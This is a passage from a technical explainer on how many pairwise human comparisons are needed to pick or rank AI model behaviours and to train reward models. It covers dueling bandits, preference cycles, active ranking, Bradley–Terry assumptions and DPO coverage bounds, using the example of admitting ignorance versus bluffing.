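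The difficulty is that nobody tells the learner which rival to use. Saad and colleagues split the cost into two parts. Suppose there are *K* options, and at least *s<sub>i</sub>* of them beat option *i* by a gap of *g<sub>i</sub>* or more. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the costs are

$$\text{exploring:}\;\; \sum_i \frac{K}{s_i\,g_i^2} + \ln\frac1\delta\,\max_i\frac{K}{s_i\,g_i^2}, \qquad \text{certifying:}\;\; \ln\frac1\delta\,\sum_i\frac{1}{g_i^2}$$

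Exploring means searching for a rival that clearly beats option *i*. If *s<sub>i</sub>* of the *K* options do, the learner has to try about *K*/*s<sub>i</sub>* of them, with around 1/*g<sub>i</sub>*² labels each. Certifying means collecting enough labels against that rival to be sure it beats *i*. Looking only for the strongest rivals makes the search longer but reduces the labels needed to certify, while accepting weaker ones does the reverse. The best balance depends on the preferences, and the algorithm finds it without knowing them in advance.

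In the hard version of the 16-way example, suppose the best way beats every rival only 55% of the time, but each rival loses to one other rival 90% of the time. Exploring takes about 1,800 comparisons and certifying about 280, for a total of roughly 2,080 instead of 17,974. If each rival has two such opponents, the total falls to about 1,180. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large, so they are better for comparing situations than for deciding how many comparisons to run.

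The algorithm starts with a small number of comparisons and doubles it until the result is certain enough. At each stage, it scores every surviving option on its result against the strongest opponent found so far and on its weaker results against the other survivors. It then drops the lowest-scoring eighth and repeats. It stops when it either confirms that the remaining option beats all the others or shows that every dropped option loses to at least one other option.

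Both parts of the cost are unavoidable. For certifying, any method that works whatever the gaps are must use on average at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\,\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}\,\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\Delta_{i,\max}^2}$$

comparisons, where Δ<sub>*i*,max</sub> is the largest gap by which any rival beats option *i*. With 16 ways and the same gap in every pair, that is 151 at 70% and 2,414 at 55%. Both numbers are about twice the floor of Zhu and colleagues, whose learner knows the win rate beforehand. For exploring, Saad and colleagues take any set of preferences and rearrange which rivals beat which options, without changing the sizes of the gaps. Some rearrangement hides the useful opponents well enough that, with probability at least δ, the search takes about as long as their formula predicts.

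The lower bound on exploring applies to unlucky runs, not to the average. When the permitted failure probability is very small, an older method by Zohar Karnin needs close to the same number of comparisons on average as certifying alone. But the number that suffices in nearly every run can be up to *K* times as large. A developer who must contract for a fixed number of comparisons needs the larger number.

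In simulations with 64 options, the new algorithm used fewer comparisons than a method that relies on the best option's gaps. Karnin's method was sometimes competitive at that size but did far worse than the new algorithm as the number of options rose to 900. For 16 behaviors with similar gaps, a plain tournament is probably good enough. The more elaborate search is useful when there are many options, or when the best one has a close rival that loses badly to another option.

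### When no option beats all the others

There may be no Condorcet winner to find. Suppose users fall into three equal groups, and each group has a perfectly consistent order of preference:

- The first group likes a plain admission best, then a hedged guess, then a pointer to the parish records.
- The second group likes the hedged guess best, then the pointer, then the admission.
- The third group likes the pointer best, then the admission, then the hedged guess.

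Two thirds of users prefer the admission to the guess, two thirds prefer the guess to the pointer, and two thirds prefer the pointer to the admission. In a knock-out tournament among these three, whichever behavior sits out the first match wins. More labels would make the developer more confident in the result, but it would still depend on the order of the matches.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the usual reward model, which gives each answer a score, cannot reproduce the majority's choice in every pair when those choices contain such a cycle. They also prove that, with three or more labelers, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty very quickly as the number of answers, *n*, grows. The chance that some answer beats all the others falls toward zero, roughly as 1/√*n* with three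 labelers.

These results assume that each labeler's ranking is random, though some rankings can be more likely than others. Real labelers may agree more than that. Most people probably prefer any honest reply to an invented organ builder, so cycles are more likely among several kinds of honest reply than between honest replies and bluffs. Cycles do occur in practice, though. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) points to search-engine data in which Condorcet winners are regularly missing. Language models also produce cycles when asked to choose between pairs of options, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles as a mixture of several consistent orders, much like the three groups of users.

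Researchers have proposed other definitions of the best option for these cases. A *Copeland winner* beats the most rivals, and a *Borda winner* has the highest chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) adds the *von Neumann winner*, a set of probabilities for choosing among the options. A reply drawn with these probabilities beats any fixed alternative at least half the time on average. A von Neumann winner always exists, and it gives the Condorcet winner, if there is one, a probability of 100%.

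The definitions can conflict. Suppose the admission beats the guess 60% of the time, the guess beats the pointer 70% of the time, and the pointer beats the admission 55% of the time.

| Way | Rivals beaten | Borda score | Probability in the von Neumann winner | Borda score after adding a copy of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain admission | 1 | 52.5% | 57% | 55.0% |
| Hedged guess | 1 | 55.0% | 14% | 53.3% |
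| Pointer to records | 1 | 42.5% | 29% | 38.3% |

All three tie as Copeland winners. The hedged guess is the Borda winner because it does well against the pointer, yet it has the smallest share in the von Neumann winner. The last column shows a weakness that Dudík and colleagues point out in both the Copeland and Borda definitions. If the developer adds a second, equivalent wording of the hedged guess to the list, the plain admission becomes the winner under both, although nobody's preferences have changed. In the von Neumann winner, the two wordings split the probability that the original had. A list of 16 ways could easily contain several rewordings of the same idea.

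But a von Neumann winner would make the assistant answer the same question differently at different times, which some developers may want. Liu and colleagues study Nash learning from human feedback, a training method in which two language models compete to produce the preferred answer. They show that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the method settles on a mixture of answers exactly when no single answer beats all the others. Under the same conditions, standard RLHF tends to settle on one answer, which suppresses the minority's preference.

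Dropping the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists can also require more comparisons. The simplest way to find a Copeland winner is to settle all 120 pairs, which takes 98 labels per pair at 70%, or 11,760 in total, compared with 825 for the tournament. Zoghi and colleagues avoid many of these comparisons. If the leading option loses to only one rival, the learner can rule out any option shown to lose to two, without settling that option's remaining pairs.

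If the cycle comes from different kinds of users, the assistant may be able to tell those users apart. Dudík and colleagues let the choice of answer depend on *context*, meaning whatever the system knows about the user and the question. The options being compared are then whole policies, such as "admit ignorance to researchers and offer a guess to casual users". The number of policies can be enormous, but the amount of comparison data needed grows only with its logarithm.

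## Ranking all the options: pairs drawn at random or chosen adaptively

A developer may want more than the single best behavior, such as a shortlist of four behaviors to test more closely or a ranking of all 16 for choosing fallbacks. With passive collection, the developer fixes the pairs beforehand, sends them to many labelers at once, and ranks the behaviors when the labels come back. With active collection, the developer uses the early labels to choose which pairs to compare next.

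Both approaches can rank options by Borda score (an option's chance of beating a randomly drawn rival), even when preferences contain a cycle. If preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, the Borda order matches the order of the model's scores.

### Counting wins

The simplest passive method ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that this finds the top *k* of *n* options with high probability after a number of comparisons proportional to

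$$\frac{n\ln n}{(\tau_k-\tau_{k+1})^2}$$

where τ<sub>*k*</sub> is the Borda score of the option in place *k*. Only the lead at the boundary between the top group and the rest matters. The result needs no assumption about the win rates, and no other way of analyzing randomly drawn pairs can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

Suppose the best of the 16 ways leads the second by 0.05 in Borda score and each of the other 14 by 0.2. Borda scores average one half, so the best scores 0.678, the second 0.628 and the others 0.478 each. In a Bradley–Terry model with these scores, the best way beats the second 55% of the time and each of the others 69% of the time. The formula gives 16 × 2.77 / 0.0025, or about 17,700 comparisons.

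That figure is only an order of magnitude. With the constants in Shah and Wainwright's proof, guaranteeing at most one error in 256 takes around 150,000 comparisons, while their lower bound shows only that fewer than about 200 would be too few. A normal approximation gives a more practical estimate. With 35 labels for every pair, or 4,200 in all, the best way has about a 95% chance of winning the most comparisons.

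Comparing every pair equally often takes fewer comparisons than drawing pairs at random. With random draws, some options appear in more comparisons and so have more chances to win. This adds noise to the win counts, and reaching the same 95% takes about 11,300 comparisons. Dividing each option's wins by its number of comparisons removes most of the added noise.

### Dropping options once their place is clear

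Most of those comparisons involve the 14 weaker ways, whose place is clear long before the top two separate. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, analyze a method that stops spending labels on such options. To find the top *k*, it works in rounds:

1. Compare each unplaced option once with a rival drawn at random from all the others, and update the option's win rate.
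2. Sort the unplaced options by win rate, and compute a margin of error that shrinks with the number of rounds.
3. Put an option in the top group if its win rate exceeds that of the option just below the cutoff by more than the margin. Put it in the bottom group if it trails the option just above the cutoff by more than the margin.
4. Stop running comparisons for options that now have a place, although they can still serve as rivals. Reduce the number of open places in the top group by one for each option that entered it.
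5. Repeat until every option has a place.

For a complete ranking, the method uses *n* groups of one option each. After *t* rounds the margin is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(125\,n\ln(1.12\,t)/\delta\big)}{t}}$$

where δ is the permitted failure probability. The margin holds in every round at once, so the developer doesn't need to know the leads in advance.

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is

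$$\sum_{i\le k}\frac{1}{(\tau_i-\tau_{k+1})^2}+\sum_{i>k}\frac{1}{(\tau_k-\tau_i)^2}$$

Each option's contribution now depends on its own distance from the boundary, whereas the passive formula uses the smallest distance for every option. In the example, the best and second-best ways contribute 400 each and the other 14 contribute 25 each, for a total of 1,150.

Without logarithmic factors, the passive figure is 6,400 and the active one is 1,150, a reduction by a factor of about 5.6. Comparing 17,700 with 1,150 overstates the reduction as fifteenfold, because only the passive figure includes its logarithmic factor. At a 5% failure probability, including the active bound's logarithmic factor raises 1,150 to about 12,300.

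Running the method on the example gives the same ratio. Heckel and colleagues found the margin in their proof very conservative and used a much smaller one in simulations. With the smaller margin, the 14 weaker ways typically drop out after about 214 rounds, and the top two separate after about 3,600.

| Finding the best of 16 in the example | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Passive formula | 17,700 |
| Passive formula without its logarithm | 6,400 |
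| Active formula without its logarithmic factor | 1,150 |
| Active formula with its logarithmic factor, 5% failure | 12,300 |
| Equal labels for every pair, lead known beforehand, about 5% failure | 4,200 |
| Elimination with the smaller margin, 5% failure | 10,200 |
| The same margin without dropping any option | 57,500 |

The elimination method still needs more than twice as many comparisons as the passive plan with 35 labels per pair, partly because it uses each label to update only one of the two options, and partly because the passive plan relies on knowing the lead. If the true lead were 0.02 instead of 0.05, the passive plan would pick the wrong option about a quarter of the time with its 4,200 labels, and the developer would get no warning. The elimination method would keep collecting labels until it could tell which option was best.

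Most of the labels the method still needs go to separating the last two options, because it keeps comparing each of them with randomly chosen options. If the developer assumes that the option with the higher Borda score also wins head to head, the two can be compared directly. About 270 labels are then enough to identify the better option with 95% confidence when it is preferred 55% of the time. That assumption holds in a Bradley–Terry model, but it can fail when preferences contain a cycle. In the earlier three-way example, the hedged guess had the highest Borda score but lost head to head to the plain admission.

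Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, use the same assumption to decide how often to compare each pair. Their method fits scores to the labels so far, then takes each pair with one option inside the current top group and one outside, and calculates how well the labels would fit if the two swapped places. It favors comparisons that would make the most plausible swap less plausible, and stops when no swap fits well enough. As the permitted failure probability approaches zero, the average number of comparisons matches the theoretical minimum, including constants. At an ordinary limit such as 5%, the average may be well above that minimum.

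### When adaptivity saves little

Active collection doesn't reduce the number of comparisons if every option is equally far from the boundary, because no option is easy to drop early. If the best option led all 15 others by 0.05, the active formula would give 16 × 400 = 6,400, the same as the passive formula without its logarithm. Active collection helps more when scores are spread out. With 16 evenly spaced scores, it finds the best option with about a sixth as many comparisons as passive collection, and this advantage grows in proportion to the number of options. Heckel and colleagues cite an online survey about environmental proposals for New York City, where the scores were spread out enough for active collection to need far fewer comparisons.

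A complete ranking, by contrast, requires telling every option apart from its neighbors. When scores are evenly spaced, every option's nearest neighbor is equally close, so choosing pairs adaptively again reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor.

Ranking by Borda score also takes many comparisons in the original example, where the better way wins 70% of the time in every pair. Two neighbors in the order have the same win rate against each of the other 14 ways and differ only in their comparison with each other. Their Borda scores are therefore just 0.027 apart, and the active formula gives 22,500 comparisons for a full ranking. The sorting procedure with repeated labels needed at most about 1,035 on average. It compares neighbors directly, but it assumes a consistent order, which the Borda method doesn't require.

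Near-ties account for many of the comparisons in any full ranking, so an error tolerance like the one described earlier can greatly reduce the number needed. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, apply such a tolerance to differences in score, and their labelers see the whole list instead of pairs. If each labeler orders all the options, the number of orderings needed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list, although each ordering is much more work than a comparison. If labelers name only their favorite, the number of labels needed depends on how often the least popular option is chosen. Hardly anyone would choose an answer that names an invented organ builder, so it would take a great many labels to find out which of two such answers is worse.

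In a small test in *Interestingness First Classifiers* (Sato, 2025), active ranking did no better than counting wins. A language model judged which of two data features would make a more interesting basis for a prediction, using one dataset with five features and another with seven. Sato estimated each feature's Borda score from between 8 and 256 comparisons and checked the results against estimates from 4,096. The two methods had almost the same average error, and active ranking left many pairs unresolved. Sato preferred counting wins because all its comparisons can run in parallel.

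The test was too short for elimination to show much benefit. With the margin from Heckel and colleagues' proof and a 5% failure probability, the method needs about 890 comparisons before it can place even the most extreme of five options. Until then, it only compares options with random rivals, as the passive method does. Sato also measured the average error over all the scores, whereas elimination leaves the scores of easy options imprecise by design. The result is a reason to doubt elimination when comparisons are few, but it doesn't show much about how well elimination finds the best of many options with thousands of labels.

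### Skipping comparisons whose answers are implied

Choosing pairs adaptively helps much more when the developer knows how the options relate to each other. Jamieson and Nowak's ideal-point model, used earlier to place the 16 ways on a line, allows any number of dimensions *d*. With two dimensions, each way is a point with confidence on one axis and the amount of further help on the other.

Each comparison asks which side of a line the ideal point is on. The line runs halfway between the two options, at right angles to the line joining them. Together, the 120 dividing lines cut the map into regions, and all the ideal points in one region produce the same ranking. The number of regions *Q* follows from adding one option at a time:

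$$Q(n,d)=Q(n-1,d)+(n-1)\,Q(n-1,d-1)$$

with *Q*(1, *d*) = *Q*(*n*, 0) = 1. For long lists this grows in proportion to *n*<sup>2*d*</sup>, so about 2*d* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits are enough to name a ranking.

| Dimensions | Possible rankings of 16 options | Minimum number of perfect labels by counting | 2*d* log<sub>2</sub> *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 6,701 | 13 | 16 |
| 3 | 225,101 | 18 | 24 |
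| No map | 20.9 trillion | 45 | – |

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm adds the options in random order and tracks the region where the ideal point could still be. Before requesting a label for a pair, it checks whether the pair's dividing line crosses that region. If the line misses the region, every remaining ideal point implies the same answer, so the algorithm fills it in without a label. If the line crosses the region, the algorithm requests a label, which rules out the part of the region on one side of the line.

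The region soon becomes small, so most lines miss it. Once the algorithm has ranked *k* options, the chance that it needs a question about a particular pair involving the next option is at most proportional to *d*/*k*². There are *k* such pairs, so the new option requires about *d*/*k* questions on average. Over the whole list, these add up to a total proportional to *d* log *n*. The proof treats all possible rankings as equally likely. In simulations with 100 options and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never used more than twice the minimum number of questions.

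The algorithm needs more questions in the worst case. With two or more dimensions, some arrangements contain a region with *n* − 1 sides, and the algorithm has to check every side to be sure the ideal point lies inside. For 16 options, that takes at least 15 questions.

Drawing pairs at random works very badly here, because the ranking stays uncertain if the draw misses even one side of the region. In two dimensions, a developer must draw at least 117 of the 120 pairs to have a 95% chance of determining the ranking.

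When labels are noisy, the algorithm has to repeat each question until one answer has a large enough lead. If labels are right 70% of the time and the algorithm asks 13 to 26 different questions, this takes roughly 230 to 520 labels on average. The real number is probably higher, because the later questions concern lines that pass close to the ideal point, where the two options are almost equally attractive and people are least consistent.

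Repetition also fails if one person keeps giving the same wrong answer, so Jamieson and Nowak replace the repeated question with indirect ones. To decide between A and B, the algorithm picks other options that may lie between them, and the person compares each with A and with B. On human judgments of similarity among 100 sounds, represented on a two-dimensional map, this version used 14.5% of the possible comparisons. Its rankings disagreed with people's judgments on 31% of pairs, compared with 23% for the map, which the researchers had built from all the data.

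That comparison also shows how much depends on the map, which was wrong about nearly a quarter of the judgments. The developer needs the map before asking the first question, so a map of ways to handle an unanswerable question would have to come from earlier data about which replies people find similar.

### What a Bradley–Terry assumption gains

Heckel and colleagues prove that assuming a Bradley–Terry model hardly reduces the number of comparisons needed, even though it replaces 120 separate win rates with 16 scores. If all win rates stay away from 0% and 100%, even a method that correctly assumes the model needs at least as many comparisons as the active formula gives, up to a logarithmic factor and a constant. For win rates between 25% and 75%, the constant is 0.07, which in the example gives a minimum of about 185 comparisons at a 5% failure probability.

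This is because options with similar scores in such a model are almost evenly matched. If 16 options have evenly spaced scores and the best beats the worst 75% of the time, each option beats the one just below it only 51.8% of the time. The developer therefore learns little more from comparing two neighbors directly than from comparing each of them with random rivals.

The assumption is useful when some win rates are close to 100%. This happens, for example, in a model where each option beats the one ranked just below it 70% of the time, because the leads add up until the best option almost never loses to the worst. If labels are perfectly predictable, a sorting method can find the best option with a number of comparisons proportional to *n* log *n*, while the elimination method's bound grows as *n*² log *n*. Estimating all the scores may also take fewer comparisons with active collection.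 *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (2026) covers a family of models that includes Bradley–Terry. Its active algorithm takes time proportional to *n* log *n*, while its algorithm for pairs fixed in advance uses about *n*² queries, ignoring logarithms.

### What a wrong Bradley–Terry assumption costs

Methods that rely on the model can fail badly when it is slightly wrong. Heckel and colleagues started with ten options that followed a Bradley–Terry model and replaced a growing share of the win rates with random numbers. As the share grew, two active methods that depend on consistent preferences needed far more comparisons and often named the wrong winner, while the elimination method kept working throughout.

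Shah and Wainwright found the same with passive data. They compared counting wins with Spectral MLE, a method built for Bradley–Terry data, on 500 simulated options. Both methods found the top quarter perfectly when the data followed the Bradley–Terry model. Spectral MLE failed when a single option always beat the top quarter and always lost to everything else, but counting wins still worked. Counting wins also did better on real data from the earlier experiment on distances between cities, which had 16 items and 408 comparisons.

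These failures come from particular methods. If every pair has the same number of labels, an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit of the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their win counts, even if the model is wrong. A wrong model then distorts the predicted win rates without changing the ranking.

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), argues that the number of comparisons jumps from order *n* log *n* to order *n*²/γ² if win rates differ from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model by up to γ, however small γ is. The proof does not establish this. It derives a minimum of ln *n*/(4γ²), then equates that with *n*²/γ² without a valid step. For 16 options and γ = 0.08, the first expression is about 108 and the second is 40,000. The proof, which is in the appendix, also concerns finding the best option, while the main text concerns the order of neighboring options.

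The formula is implausible because it implies that a nearly correct model needs far more comparisons than a badly wrong one. It also conflicts with Shah and Wainwright's theorem if the goal is the Borda order, because counting wins achieves the *n* log *n* rate whatever the win rates are. If the goal is the order of some underlying scores, a wrong model can put two close options in the wrong order, and more labels of the same kind will not correct it.

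Users with different preferences create exactly this problem, as in the earlier example where the hedged guess won 55% of comparisons but the plain admission had the higher average score. The remedy there was to give each user the same pair several times. If a user picks the admission *W* times out of *d*, one of the methods of Aiyer and Shao estimates that user's lead for it as

$$H_W-H_{d-W},\qquad H_m=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m,\quad H_0=0$$

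on the Bradley–Terry scale, and then averages over users. The usual estimate, ln(*W*/(*d* − *W*)), becomes infinite when a user always gives the same answer. Cutting it off at a maximum value introduces a bias, and in the worst case the number of repeats must then grow as 1/Δ² instead of log(1/Δ), where Δ is again the smallest difference that matters.

Logarithmic growth can still require many repeats. In this example, the guess comes out ahead on average under the formula until each user has answered 14 times, because the users who prefer the admission by 4 points almost always give the same answer, and a few repeats can't show how strong that preference is. Another of Aiyer and Shao's methods varies the number of repeats at random, so that most users answer only a few times and some answer many. The average number of answers per user then stays bounded however small Δ is. Existing datasets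 rarely have enough repeats even for this method. One release from the chatbot-comparison site LM Arena contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per person, and those votes covered many different prompts and models.

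## Extending the preference to new prompts: bounds for reward models and policies

Every bound so far assumes the 16 ways are a fixed list, and every label compares two of them. A released assistant has no such list. One person asks who built a village organ, another asks what a neighbor's house sold for in 1962, and each admission of ignorance is worded differently. Labelers will never see most of these questions. The best way can also depend on the question. A hedged guess may help someone who asks how long soup keeps but harm someone who asks about the dose of a drug.

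A developer who treated each question as a separate problem would need a 225-comparison tournament for each one. For 10,000 questions, that would take 2.25 million comparisons, and the developer would still know nothing about the next question. To predict preferences on new questions, the developer has to use what people preferred on one question as evidence about others.

### Learning weights instead of a list

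The usual solution is to describe each prompt and answer by *d* numbers, known as features, and to assume that the score is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(x,y)=\theta_1\phi_1(x,y)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(x,y)$$

One feature φ might measure how confident the answer sounds, and another whether it points to a source. If labelers prefer the admission about the organ, training lowers the weight θ on unsupported confidence, and the score of an invented house price falls too. There are only *d* weights to learn, however many prompts there are. In practice, the language model's final layer is removed, and the numbers that fed it are used as the features. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 of them.

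Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit in this setting. They assume that the features are fixed and that the true score really is a weighted sum of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, a fit to *n* comparisons then satisfies

$$\text{mean squared error of the predicted leads}\;\le\; C\,\kappa^2\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

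where the average runs over the pairs in the dataset, *C* is an unspecified constant and κ depends on the range of the scores.

Ignoring constants, the squared error is about *d*/*n*. Predicting leads to within about 0.1 requires a squared error of 0.01, which takes 5,000 comparisons with 50 features and 409,600 with 4,096. If the true win rate is 70%, an error of 0.1 gives a prediction of 68% or 72%. If it is 55%, the true lead is only 0.20, so the same error is half the lead.

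The constants are substantial. A standard large-sample approximation for this kind of fit multiplies *d*/*n* by 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the win rate. At a 70% win rate, that factor is 4.8, which raises the two estimates to about 24,000 and nearly 2 million.

The worst-case factor κ can be much larger. It equals 1/(σ(*M*)(1 − σ(*M*))), where *M* is a limit on the size of the leads. It is 4.8 for a limit of 0.85, 22 for a limit of 3 and 150 for a limit of 5, and beyond that it grows roughly as *e*<sup>*M*</sup>. It grows because labels become nearly unanimous when leads are large. A lead of 5 means a 99.3% win rate and a lead of 6 means 99.8%, so it takes hundreds of labels to tell them apart. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace κ² with κ but add a logarithmic factor. With a limit of 3, that replacement reduces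 the multiplier from 490 to 22. A developer who needs only the right order can ignore much of this.

When labelers rank several answers at once, *n* in the bound of Zhu and colleagues counts rankings, not the pairs made from them.

### The number of features that matter

The figure of 409,600 treats all 4,096 features as equally important. If the compared answers hardly differ along most directions in feature space, a fit with a mild penalty on large weights mostly ignores those directions. Statisticians measure what remains with an *effective dimension*:

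$$d_{\text{eff}}=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}$$

Here *s<sub>j</sub>* is the mean squared difference between compared answers along direction *j*, and λ is the strength of the penalty. A direction adds nearly 1 to the effective dimension if *s<sub>j</sub>* is far above λ, and nearly 0 if *s<sub>j</sub>* is far below λ. Suppose *s<sub>j</sub>* is 1 along 20 directions and 0.0001 along the other 4,076, and λ is 0.01. The effective dimension is then about 60, and the estimate falls from 409,600 comparisons to about 6,000.

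That saving requires the preference to depend only on those 20 directions. A sincere "I don't know" and a false one from a model that does know might differ along a direction in which the compared answers hardly vary. The fit would then miss the distinction the developer cares about. A developer can compute the spreads *s<sub>j</sub>* from the data, but whether the preference lies within the well-spread directions depends on the true weights, which the labels are being used to estimate. Nobody knows the effective dimension of a real preference such as honesty about ignorance. InstructGPT's training also changed the features along with the weights, as Zhu and colleagues note, so even *d* had no fixed value. The next section covers measurements of how behavior improves with more comparisons, but these are only indirect evidence about the effective dimension.

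### Margin and connectivity

A reward model with low average error on the dataset's own pairs may still do poorly on pairs that arise from users' questions. Pukdee and colleagues define exact measures of the two conditions mentioned earlier, lopsided preferences and well-connected comparisons, and use them to bound how well a reward model orders pairs from a different source.

The *margin* of a pair is its true lead, 0.85 for a 70% win rate. A predicted order can be wrong only if the error in the lead is at least as large as the margin. For any threshold *k*, their argument gives

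$$\text{share of pairs in the right order}\;\ge\;P(\text{margin}\ge k)-\frac{\text{mean squared error of the leads}}{k^2}$$

If 80% of users' pairs have a margin of at least 0.85 and the mean squared error is 0.05, the reward model orders at least 73% of all the pairs correctly. If the minimum margin for that 80% is only 0.20, the mean squared error must be below 0.003 to guarantee the same 73%.

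*Connectivity* measures how well agreement on the compared pairs guarantees agreement elsewhere. Take any two candidate score functions *f* and *g*. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

$$\frac{\text{mean squared disagreement between } f \text{ and } g \text{ about the leads of compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ over the answers used for testing}}$$

If it is near zero, two reward models can fit the labels almost equally well and still disagree about the answers that matter.

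For a single prompt, the compared answers form a graph in which each answer is a point and each line joins a compared pair. A line's weight is that pair's share of the comparisons. If the test treats all *m* answers equally, connectivity is *m* times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a standard matrix built from those weights. Here are the values for four replies to the organ question: a bluff, a hedged guess, an admission and a pointer to the records.

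| Share of comparisons given to each pair | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| All six pairs equally | 2.67 |
| Bluff–guess, guess–admission and admission–pointer, a third each | 0.78 |
| Bluff–guess 49%, admission–pointer 49%, guess–admission 2% | 0.08 |
| Bluff–guess 50%, admission–pointer 50% | 0 |

With the 2% link, only 20 of 1,000 comparisons are between a reply that guesses and one that doesn't. If labels are about 70% accurate, the estimated lead of the admission over the guess has a standard error of about 0.5. Comparing all six pairs equally often reduces the standard error to about 0.12 with the same number of labels.

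Pukdee and colleagues' theorem covers neural networks as well as weighted sums, but its bound on squared error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*. The bound is also inversely proportional to connectivity, so halving the connectivity quadruples the number of comparisons needed to guarantee the same error.

The experiments tested the theory on 16 artificial items, each serving as both a prompt and a possible answer, with true scores between −1 and 1. Spreading the scores out evenly without changing their order made the ranking easier to learn, especially from few comparisons. The experiments also varied connectivity by changing how often the rejected answer was very bad or very good. Both extremes lowered connectivity, from above 3 to below 0.04, and accuracy fell with it. But high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, and raising it helped only when the margins were already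 large.

Even in this small problem, the typical error in the scores was 0.24 after 128 comparisons and still 0.10 after 32,768. In a version where preferences did not follow any Bradley–Terry model, predicted win rates were off by 6.6 percentage points on average after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points when they did follow one.

The same paper measures connectivity on real data. For each of four datasets, the researchers trained a reward model, a weighted sum of Llama-3.1-8B features, on 10,000 comparisons. They then tested all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

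| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10<sup>−4</sup>) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit replies) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety datasets despite smaller margins, which fits the theory. But there were only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The margins also come from the fitted models, and a margin of 9 implies a win rate above 99.9%, far more agreement than human labelers show. The true margins are unknown, and the researchers say it is unclear how to measure them.

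The way a developer generates answers affects both quantities. A common method is to generate *N* answers to a prompt, ask which is best, and pair that answer with a rejected one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a Bradley–Terry fit learns from such pairs. If the rejected answer is a separate random draw, the fitted reward for an answer at quality quantile *u* exceeds that for one at quantile *v* by about (*N* − 1) ln(*u*/*v*). Between the 90th percentile and the median, the difference is 0.59 when *N* is 2 and 4.1 when *N* is 8. The same increase in *N* reduces the share of chosen answers that come from the worse half from 25% to 0.4%, so the data contain very little information about how mediocre answers rank against each other.

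They recommend a large *N* when labels are scarce and a small one when answers are expensive to generate. The theory assumes that the labeler always finds the best answer, and it counts each choice as one label. For a person, picking the best of eight answers takes at least as much work as seven comparisons, so a large *N* saves less work than the label count suggests.

### An answer the starting model almost never gives

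A reward model can be accurate on nearly every pair in its dataset and still produce a bad policy. Suppose there are only two answers, a bluff and an admission of ignorance, and the starting model gives the admission once in a million replies. People prefer the admission 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.85 in log-odds. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the best policy would multiply the odds of admission by 23 million and admit ignorance 96% of the time.

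The developer now collects 100,000 comparisons, drawing both answers from the starting model. The expected number of comparisons that include an admission is 0.2, and there is an 82% chance that none does. Every comparison is then between two bluffs, so no training method can learn from the labels that people prefer admissions. Any larger dataset has the same problem if admissions are rare enough.

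Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, turn this into a theorem about DPO. With two answers and a badly chosen starting model, there is a fixed chance that every policy DPO produces stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective until the number of comparisons exceeds

$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

At β = 0.02 this is only about 260, but at β = 0.01 it is about 134,000. Both values are realistic, since InstructGPT's best results came with β between 0.01 and 0.02. Drawing new pairs from the current policy during training does not remove the problem, because a policy trained only on bluffs keeps producing bluffs.

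Rare answers can also cause the opposite mistake. If a strange answer appears in only one comparison and wins, nothing in the data contradicts that label. An ordinary fit may then give the answer a very high score, and a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer will choose it every time. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which such a policy loses at least 0.1 in score on average, however many comparisons the developer collects.

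Their remedy is to be pessimistic. For each policy, the learner calculates the lowest average score still plausible given the labels, then chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest. The loss then shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the data represent the best policy's answers. They prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The usual KL penalty has a similar but rougher effect.

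### The price of poor coverage

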